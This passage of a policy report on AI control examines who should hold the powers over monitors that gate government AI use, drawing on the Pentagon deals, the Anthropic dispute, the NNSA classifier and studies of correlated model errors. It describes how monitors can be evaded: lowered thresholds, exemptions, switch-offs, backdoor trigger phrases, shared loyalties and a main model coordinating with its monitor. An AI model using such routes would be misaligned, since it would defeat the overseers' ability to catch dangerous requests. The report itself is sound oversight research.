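| Permitted use | All lawful purposes, consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | The system won't independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The deal can't lead to OpenAI's models powering them |
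| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies | Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |
| Filters | None | OpenAI has full discretion over its "safety stack" and can run and update classifiers |
| Deployment | None | Cloud only, with no models on devices in the field |
| Staff | None | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance are "in the loop" |

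The last three rows matter most for a monitor, and the only evidence for them is OpenAI's own statements. The unpublished part of the contract may well contain these terms, but outsiders can't check their wording or any exceptions.

The quoted text is also weaker than OpenAI's red lines. They rule out directing autonomous weapons altogether, but the clause forbids it only where a law or policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. The only dated Pentagon policy in the quoted clauses is a 2023 directive, cited for its rules on testing autonomous systems.

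It is also unclear what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims full discretion over the filters. The "safety and oversight protocols" might include OpenAI's classifiers or only the military's own procedures. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whose account favours OpenAI. She said the Pentagon's position was "refuse whatever requests you want", so long as OpenAI didn't try to govern military operations through usage policies.

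OpenAI presents the cloud-only rule mainly as a safeguard against autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the weapon. Critics doubt that it achieves this. Glover reports an unnamed source's objection that much of the work of identifying and tracking a target happens in the cloud before any weapon fires, and that mass surveillance needs the cloud anyway. But the rule does help a monitor, because every request can pass through OpenAI's classifiers if OpenAI runs the system, whereas a government with its own copy of the model could run it without them. The classifiers would still have trouble with a request such as "find every truck in these images", which doesn't show what will happen to the trucks.

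### The reported Google terms

Google made its own deal in April. The terms on filters come from a single report by the technology news site The Information. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it. According to the report, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. The contract also states that nobody should use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision.

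Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who confirmed that the agreement allows all lawful use, but it, too, credits the term on filters to The Information. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the same two terms and said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. His criticism provides some corroboration if he knew the terms independently of The Information's report.

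In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) asked Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI to compare the two deals. Bullock read Google's deal as requiring it to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He saw no such requirement in what OpenAI had published, but cautioned that OpenAI had released a smaller part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

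The reporting doesn't identify which officials can ask Google to change the filters. In an approval gate, who can change the monitor would matter as much as the rule it applies. If the head of the project could have the monitor adjusted, a plan to reassign forty commanders could then go through without reaching the approvers. Requests to change the monitor should therefore also need several people's approval.

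### Anthropic's refusal and the supply-chain dispute

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon demanded that the policy allow all lawful uses, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that governments normally reserve for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

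The dispute was partly about something close to an approval rule. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he meant a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic said officials would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. Rita Lin, the judge in California, found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Still, Michael's objection to the phone call is reasonable, because a commander with minutes to act can't depend on a vendor answering. An approval gate would need approvers on call at all hours, and his objection would be weaker if those approvers held public office.

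The Pentagon had made its two designations under different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in that case also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" (RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026), but held that deliberately training Claude to refuse certain uses amounts to manipulating it.

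By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which is critical of the ruling, the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as still defending the designation on 20 November. For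 now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

If the ruling stands, it could threaten other companies' filters. The Associated Press quotes Katsas on the fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing functions the Pentagon considers "contractually authorized and necessary". OpenAI's contract authorises all lawful purposes, so a classifier that blocked a lawful request would seem to raise the same concern. The Pentagon would still have to choose to act against OpenAI, and according to Mulligan it had accepted that OpenAI's models would refuse some requests.

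### Should a vendor be able to block a government?

Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but nobody elects the staff of an AI company. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted during the dispute that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said more bluntly during the litigation that operational control does not belong to "a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

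A company's filter can also misclassify unfamiliar work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal like that during a military operation could get people killed. According to Lawfare, the government also told the court that it feared guardrails Anthropic hadn't disclosed. There was no evidence of any in Claude Gov, but three months after the designation Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that users couldn't see.

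Company executives might abuse the filter too, for example by secretly retuning the army's monitor to favour one faction. Leaving the filter with the vendor only changes which insiders could abuse it.

On the other side, a rule doesn't bind an executive that can change it whenever it gets in the way. A requirement that uses be lawful offers less protection than it seems to, because the government's own lawyers usually interpret the law first, often in secret. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, said that every bad intelligence scandal of the past thirty years had a legal memo behind it (Glover). The law can also lag behind the technology. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can buy personal data from brokers and have AI combine it, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

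A head of state may have every legal right to reassign the forty commanders, so a filter that only enforced the law would release the plan for them. If a filter held the plan back, the government could ask for changes to the filter under the Google terms as reported. An approval rule is meant to cover such requests, which are lawful but too dangerous to leave to one person.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that officials and soldiers have sometimes been the last check. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, various commanders refused orders. If AI systems take over their work, a filter may be one of the few remaining ways to block an order.

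Defenders of vendor limits can also reply that the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Judge Lin stressed that it may choose any AI supplier it likes, so a company that declines a use controls only its own product. This reply works while several companies sell similar models. If a single AGI project were far ahead of its rivals, its refusal would be a veto over what the state can do. The same lead would also make an unrestrained executive more dangerous, so both sides' arguments get stronger as the system becomes more capable.

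Together these arguments count against giving either the company or the executive sole control. Congress could settle some of the dispute by writing limits into law, but Axios reported at the time of the Google deal that Congress was far from doing so.

### Six powers over a monitor

The public argument was mostly about whether a company may say no. But control over a monitor consists of several powers, and different people can hold them. In the case of the commanders, each could be used differently:

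- **Writing the rules** decides which requests count as covered. An exemption for "scheduled rotations" would release the plan.
- **Training** decides how the monitor reads those rules. A trainer could label a hundred similar plans as ordinary and leave the text alone.
- **Setting the threshold** decides how suspicious a request must look. A small increase could release the plan.
- **Updating** lets someone replace a monitor that the approvers have tested with one they haven't.
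- **Reading the logs** is how reviewers find missed requests. It would also help the head's office learn which wordings get through.
- **Switching it off** releases everything, perhaps for an "emergency" that lasts until the transfers are complete.

The next table shows who holds these powers under each arrangement. The OpenAI entries come from the company's own account, the Google entries from The Information's report, and the Claude Gov entries from Judge Lin's findings.

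| Power | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic's Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | OpenAI | Not public, but the government can ask for changes | Not public for the monitor; Anthropic had a separate usage policy |
| Training | OpenAI, by implication | Not public | Not public |
| Setting the threshold | OpenAI, by implication | Google must help adjust settings on request | No blocking threshold, because the monitor only records scores |
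| Updating | OpenAI | Google must help adjust filters on request | Not public for the monitor; the Pentagon tests each new Claude model |
| Reading the logs | Not public | Not public | Not Anthropic; otherwise not public |
| Switching it off | OpenAI says it won't deploy without guardrails; any government right to suspend them is not public | Not public; Bullock believes Google must remove filters that block lawful uses | Not public for the monitor; Anthropic can't shut down the deployed model |

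Anthropic, which the Pentagon accused of wanting a veto, had less technical control than OpenAI claims to have. It handed the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and afterwards couldn't alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. Claude Gov's monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. In effect, Anthropic relied on the customer's promise to follow the usage policy. In its post, OpenAI makes a similar criticism of unnamed rivals, saying they reduced their guardrails and then relied mainly on usage policies.

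None of the three arrangements would clearly have stopped the plan for the commanders. OpenAI could write a classifier rule against it, but its three red lines don't mention military appointments, and a plan that a person signs isn't an automated decision. Google might have a filter that would catch the plan, but the government could ask for an adjustment that let it through. Claude Gov's monitor might have given the plan a high score, but as far as the public knows, nobody was required to read the score.

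The vendor's technical skill is most useful for training and updating the monitor. It doesn't justify letting the vendor choose the threshold, nor does the government's need for speed justify letting one official switch the monitor off. A project could require the approvers' consent to change the rules or the threshold, or to switch the monitor off. Or it could give some of these powers to a court, a legislature or another body outside both the company and the executive branch.

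### Reviewing use without the data

A company may control every setting on its monitor and still not know how well it works. Forethought points out that government contracts often require zero data retention, which bars the company from keeping the requests or the answers. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but the company cannot later look for requests the classifier missed or retrain it on them.

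Zero retention would also prevent a company from connecting requests across sessions, such as the five that the head's office made about the commanders. OpenAI's post doesn't state how long anyone keeps classified requests or who may read them.

OpenAI says its classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. But a count of blocked requests would leave out any attempts the classifiers missed. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, but the company would first have to discover the breach and be willing to lose the business. Anthropic's experience shows that a company can lose much more than one contract in a dispute with the Pentagon.

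Employees with security clearances could fill part of the gap. Being "in the loop" might mean that they read a sample of requests every week, or only that they help when the software breaks. They also depend on the government they are watching, because it grants their clearances. Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work took 18 months of vetting. An employee who saw something alarming might have no lawful way to tell colleagues without clearance, let alone the public. Forethought therefore wants better protection for whistleblowers in national security, especially a right to talk to Congress. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some staff feared dangerous uses that they "cannot see or verify".

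However, the government could keep the records secret without deleting them all by storing them on its own classified systems, as Claude Gov's monitor seems to have done with its risk scores. Forethought proposes that the law require comprehensive logs of government AI use and treat them as federal records. It also proposes that software automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body.

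Scores alone wouldn't be enough for an approval gate. Each of the five requests about the commanders would score low, so a reviewer would need their text to see what they had in common.

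## The nuclear classifier: dividing the making of a monitor between two bodies

When the Pentagon and its suppliers were arguing over who should control a filter, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had already built one with Anthropic. The NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The filter is a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the announcement on 21 August 2025.

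### Who did what

NNSA had been testing Claude since April 2024 to see whether people could use it to help develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Anthropic describes how the two then built the classifier:

1. After a year of tests, NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, or signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic to see it.
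2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

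Those three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. Every error was a miss, so the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the share of concerning prompts must equal the 3.8% of labels that were wrong. If there were 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of 219 concerning ones and correctly passed about 81 benign ones. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.6% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of labelling all 81 benign prompts correctly. In the invented project with 9,950 ordinary requests a month, that rate would produce about 360 false alarms a month.

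Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's live traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged some conversations that only discussed the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on live traffic but doesn't give its miss rate or false-alarm rate there.

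### Useful cooperation, but no check on either side

NNSA knew what a dangerous question looks like but couldn't reveal all of its reasons, while Anthropic had the conversations but needed to protect its users' data. Anthropic says working within both restrictions was the hardest part of the project. Synthetic prompts made it possible by letting NNSA judge the classifier without reading anyone's conversations and letting Anthropic test it without learning nuclear secrets.

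An approval gate could use the same method. An army's planners know which garrisons could seize the capital but would be reluctant to give an AI company the list. They could instead supply indicators, such as a request to change the command of several units within an hour's drive of parliament, and check the monitor's answers on made-up transfer plans.

But NNSA and Anthropic both wanted to stop outsiders from building a nuclear weapon, and neither was trying to restrain the other. NNSA couldn't see the live traffic, so it had to take Anthropic's word for how the classifier performed on it. Nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that NNSA had a say over the threshold or whether the classifier stayed on. Anthropic would have struggled to notice if NNSA had left an indicator off the list.

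The test wouldn't have caught a dishonest developer either. Anthropic generated the prompts, saw the results and adjusted the classifier between rounds. A dishonest developer in that position could choose prompts that its classifier handles well. Even an honest developer can end up with a classifier that does better on familiar prompts than on new ones.

The partnership also depended on people with authority over NNSA. In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The dispute was not about the classifier. If a head of state can put such a partnership in doubt with a single order, an agency in NNSA's position can't be the body that holds a monitor meant to constrain that head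 of state.

### Who could hold a monitor against the project's leaders?

A good outside holder would understand AI well enough to build or test a monitor, and could see the secret work that the monitor has to judge. The project's leaders shouldn't be able to dismiss the holder, and the holder shouldn't gain from letting requests through or from blocking them. No candidate does well on all four counts, though these ratings are rough judgements.

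| Holder | Competence | Access to secrets | Could the leaders remove it? | Own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory | High, unless the project is far ahead | Poor, since the project wants to keep its methods from rivals | They could end the contract | Gains if the project slows down |
| AI security institute | Fair | Good | Easily, if the head of government leads the project | Serves the same government |
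| Court | Low without expert staff | Good, if the law provides for it | Hard, if judges have secure posts | Little stake in the project |
| Legislative committee | Low without expert staff | Partial | Hard, though party leaders may replace members | Partisan |
| Outside evaluators | High, but there are few of them | Whatever the project allows | They could end the access | May want more work from the project |

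#### A rival laboratory

Rivals have the skills and no reason to please the project's leaders. In August 2025, PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported that the two companies had run their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both published some unflattering results, with Anthropic finding concerning behaviour in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse, and OpenAI finding that Claude's trained-in safeguards did less well against jailbreaks. But those models were already on sale, whereas a live monitor would have to read the project's secret work, which the project would be very unwilling to show a competitor.

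Some people working on AI safety have proposed solving this with a secure server run by a neutral third party. Laboratory A would send its critical code to the server, and Laboratory B would send a copy of its model with instructions to flag catastrophic actions and help with nothing else, so that B would never see A's code and A would never hold B's model. B would also want proof that A was using the model only as a monitor, not to speed up its own research, and A would have to provide that proof without revealing what its systems were doing. Nobody appears to have used such an arrangement on live work.

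For an approval gate, the server could return only a single bit per request, "hold" or "release", so very little could leak. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and prove to outsiders which program ran. If the two laboratories agreed on the program in advance, neither could swap it without the other finding out.

This would prove only that the monitor read every request that reached the server. The head of the project could still run a second copy of the main model in another building and ask it for the plan to replace forty commanders. Inspectors would have to visit regularly to look for unmonitored copies, and they would need to know where all the project's chips were.

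A rival may also be too strict. If it gains whenever the project slows down, it has a reason to flag ordinary requests, so somebody else should set the threshold.

All of this assumes a comparable rival, and Forethought warns that a single project far ahead would have none. Such a project would also know far more than any outsider about how to create and detect secret loyalties. It could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might share the loyalties of the systems they audited. The outside holder would then have to choose between its own weaker monitor and a strong one made by the project. Forethought recommends sharing the most powerful AI research capabilities with auditors. This would narrow the gap, but the auditors would still be relying on the project's own models.

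#### An AI security institute

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute have both tested Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says governments have deep expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence. Such an institute can employ staff with security clearances, so secrecy is much less of an obstacle for it than for a rival.

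It may still struggle to keep up. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said of AI that the US government "can no longer set the pace", according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. NNSA had been a leading customer for high-performance computing for thirty years, so a newer and smaller body is unlikely to do better.

An institute could reasonably hold a monitor that checks the executives of a private company. But the institute is part of the executive branch, so it is a poor choice when the head of government runs the project. An ally's institute would be harder to dismiss, and Forethought thinks allied nations should ideally oversee a centralised project. But the ally would then learn which commanders the country was thinking of moving, and might have its own views on who should hold those commands.

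#### Courts and legislative committees

Judges and legislators don't work for the head of state, so they are the natural holders if the danger comes from that office. Forethought would ideally have automatic flags about suspicious government AI go to congressional committees or to something like the courts that hear cases under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Those courts rule in secret on government requests for surveillance. A similar court could review a flagged transfer plan without publishing it.

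The proposal covers flags about what an AI system does, but a monitor could send flags about people's requests in the same way. The flag would have to bypass the project's staff, or the head's office could stop it. A committee that meets every other Tuesday might read the flag too late, so the gate should still hold the request for the approvers, and the committee should be able to see if somebody releases the request early.

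A committee would also need staff to sort the invented project's 244 flags a month, and Forethought says legislatures often lack access and capacity. It suggests hiring technical experts through fellowships, reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, more capacity to examine AI used for national security.

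Partisanship affects legislators more than judges. Forethought expects Congress to have stronger incentives for oversight when the president's opponents control it. A committee whose majority supports the head of state might therefore ignore the flags. Sending each flag to the senior members of both parties would make it harder to suppress, but would also make leaks more likely.

#### Auditors and embedded evaluators

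In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

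This is much more than outside evaluators used to get, but employees are not allowed to share customer data with METR, which presumably prevents it from reading the requests that a classifier let through. METR could look at how Anthropic trained the classifier and still be unable to measure its miss rate on real traffic.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a public authority, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

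OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators on 16 November. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, pledged in September.

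Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear could limit what evaluators learn, whichever account is right.

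Payment creates a further conflict of interest. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against other significant commercial ties of this kind. A court or legislature could pay the evaluators instead, but there would still be a shortage of people, since most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) points out. Better funding also wouldn't fix the test methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about untested settings.

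### An illustration: three bodies, two votes

Since each candidate has weaknesses, a project could divide the powers over its monitor among several of them. Forethought recommends a similar division inside AI projects, with different human teams controlling different stages of development even after AI could do all the work. The design below applies the idea to outside bodies. Both the design and its numbers are invented for illustration.

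| Body | Duty | What it must not see |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee with members from several parties | Writes the rule and the lists of covered and ordinary requests | The secret test examples |
| Outside laboratory | Trains the monitor | The secret test examples |
| Evaluators appointed and paid by a court | Test the monitor | Nothing: they can inspect the training data and code |

The project runs the main model and has no vote. Any change to the monitor, including raising its threshold or switching it off, needs the consent of two of the three bodies.

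The committee first writes a rule that any plan to move ten or more commanders within a year needs three approvals, and that requests from the same office count together. The laboratory trains a monitor on examples it generates from the committee's lists. The evaluators then write 400 requests of their own, half of which the rule covers, and draw on classified knowledge for some of them. They run these requests on a sealed server and tell the laboratory only that the monitor missed 24 of the 200 covered requests, mostly ones spread over several sessions.

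The laboratory retrains the monitor, and the evaluators test it again with new examples, so that the monitor can't pass by learning the old ones. This time it misses 10. All three bodies accept this result and record a digital fingerprint of the monitor, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if anyone alters them. Forethought suggests keeping such fingerprints in several safe places to reveal tampering. The gate's software checks the running monitor against the fingerprint every day and holds all requests if they don't match.

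In October the head of the project asks for an exemption for "scheduled rotations", because the approvers are slowing down routine work. The head's party has a majority on the committee, which votes yes. The laboratory trains a trial version of the monitor with the exemption, and the evaluators run it on their secret examples, which include a plan to replace forty commanders, labelled a scheduled rotation. The current monitor holds that plan for approval, but the trial version lets it through. The laboratory and the evaluators vote no, and the exemption fails.

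A small calculation shows what the second vote adds. Suppose the head has a probability *q* of winning over any one body, and that success with one doesn't affect the others. The probability of winning at least two of the three is

3q²(1 − q) + q³

With *q* at 10%, this is 2.8%, compared with 10% if one body held every power. Requiring all three votes would reduce it to 0.1%, but any one body could then block an urgent repair. If each body has a 10% chance of being obstructive or unreachable, a unanimous rule would stall 27% of repairs, while the two-vote rule would stall 2.8%.

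This result depends heavily on the assumption that the three bodies are independent. If there is also a 5% chance that an emergency decree makes all three comply at once, the head's overall chance of success rises from 2.8% to 7.7%. Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products went to every federal agency on the same day, so three executive-branch agencies would give much less protection than the formula suggests. The three bodies need different appointers and different sources of money.

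The two-vote rule would also let the laboratory and the evaluators, whom nobody elected, loosen the monitor over the committee's objection. A project could avoid this by requiring the committee's vote and one other for any change that releases more requests. The result in the October case would be the same.

Votes don't protect against a fault that was there from the start. The laboratory could train the first version to release any request containing a particular phrase, and the secret examples would reveal this only if one of them contained the phrase. The evaluators therefore need the training data and code as well as the finished monitor. Even then, a capable laboratory might hide the exception too well for them to find.

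## Whether the monitor and the main model can fail or act together

Dividing power over the monitor among three bodies makes it harder for one person to corrupt it, but the monitor may still miss what the main model lets through. Suppose a project has trained its main model to hold covered requests, as Forethought suggests for dual-use research, and runs a separate monitor. The head of the project asks for the plan to reassign forty commanders, and neither model holds the request. Reviewers who find this in the log will want to know whether both models made a mistake, someone tampered with both, or the models cooperated.

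### Three explanations for one missed request

People sometimes call all of these collusion, but they have different causes and call for different remedies.

Correlated errors are unintentional failures that two models make on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Both models might pass the plan because they learned from similar text that moving staff around is routine administration. If the models share a secret loyalty, somebody has trained both to favour the head of the project, and each passes the plan without needing to contact the other. In active coordination, the models respond to each other, for example if the main model signals the monitor to release the plan and the monitor complies. Strictly, collusion requires the monitor to knowingly let someone evade the rule, so correlated errors don't count.

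| Explanation | Evidence for it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors | On test requests with known labels, both models miss the same ones more often than their separate miss rates predict | Wrong labels in the test set |
| Shared loyalty | Both models miss more requests when one particular person makes them, or their training data favours that person | Ordinary deference to senior people |
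| Active coordination | Messages between the models, or leniency that disappears when the monitor can't tell whose work it is reading | A monitor's unintended preference for work like its own |

Testers can distinguish these explanations by experiment, but not from a single missed request. For example, they could submit the plan in the name of the project's previous head. A monitor that defers to rank would probably still release it, while one loyal to the current head would have no reason to.

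### How often models make the same mistakes

Correlated errors have by far the most evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared every pair of models in two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time among the 71 models in one collection, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models in the other collection, the figures were 42% and 13%.

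Models from the same developer overlapped more, as did models with the same architecture, but each factor added only about seven percentage points in the larger collection. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer, architecture and size.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure corrects for this:

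κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Goel and colleagues measure how similar two models' mistakes are with a score that is 0 if the models agree only as often as their accuracy predicts and 1 if they always agree. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

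The researchers also tested how similarity affects a model's judgement of other models. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). All nine judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor from the same family as the main model might therefore be lenient towards the main model's plans, even without loyalty or coordination.

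Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from applying an approval rule, and Goel and colleagues stress that they have shown a correlation rather than a cause. Kim and colleagues' measure is also hard to apply to a gate. If a monitor's only labels are "covered" and "ordinary", two monitors that both miss a request have necessarily given the same wrong answer, so a project needs to know how often they both miss.

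Two studies from 2026 measured something closer to this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong, Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between the models' errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Question difficulty explains only a little of the correlation, because the average fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty.

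Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. The average error correlation was 0.21 among five small open-weight models (which anyone can download), each prompted in two ways. It was 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but any two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On a second dataset, about safe and unsafe answers and so closer to a monitor's work, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

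Both studies convert the correlation *r* into a number of independent judges that *n* real ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

By this formula, Hossain and colleagues' ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and Kohli's nine were equivalent to 2.2. At the correlation Kohli found, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

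### What two checks miss together

For two checks that miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of covered requests, and whose misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share of requests that both checks would miss if they were independent, and the second is the share added by correlation. If each check misses 10% of the requests it should catch, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The square root is 0.09, so when *r* is 0.5 the second term adds 4.5 percentage points, and both checks miss 5.5% of these requests. When one check misses a request, the other also misses it 55% of the time, compared with 10% if the checks were independent.

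The table applies the formula to the invented project with 50 covered requests a month, assuming each check misses 10%. Most of the correlations come from the studies above, which measured errors of every kind on other tasks, so they only indicate a plausible range.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Both miss | Missed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent checks | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.07 | One leading and one open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 1.6% | 0.8 |
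| 0.21 | Open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| 0.39 | Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 4.5% | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | The example above | 5.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.56 | Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6.0% | 3.0 |

A second check is still worth having in every row, since a single check would miss five requests a month. But a project that assumed the two checks fail independently could misestimate the number of missed requests by a factor of six.

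The formula also assumes that either check can send a request to the approvers. If the monitors vote instead, most of the benefit can disappear. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A gate that acted on any single flag could use knowledge that only some monitors have, but any monitor's false alarm would also send a request to the approvers. If nine monitors each wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary requests, independently of one another, together they would flag about 17%.

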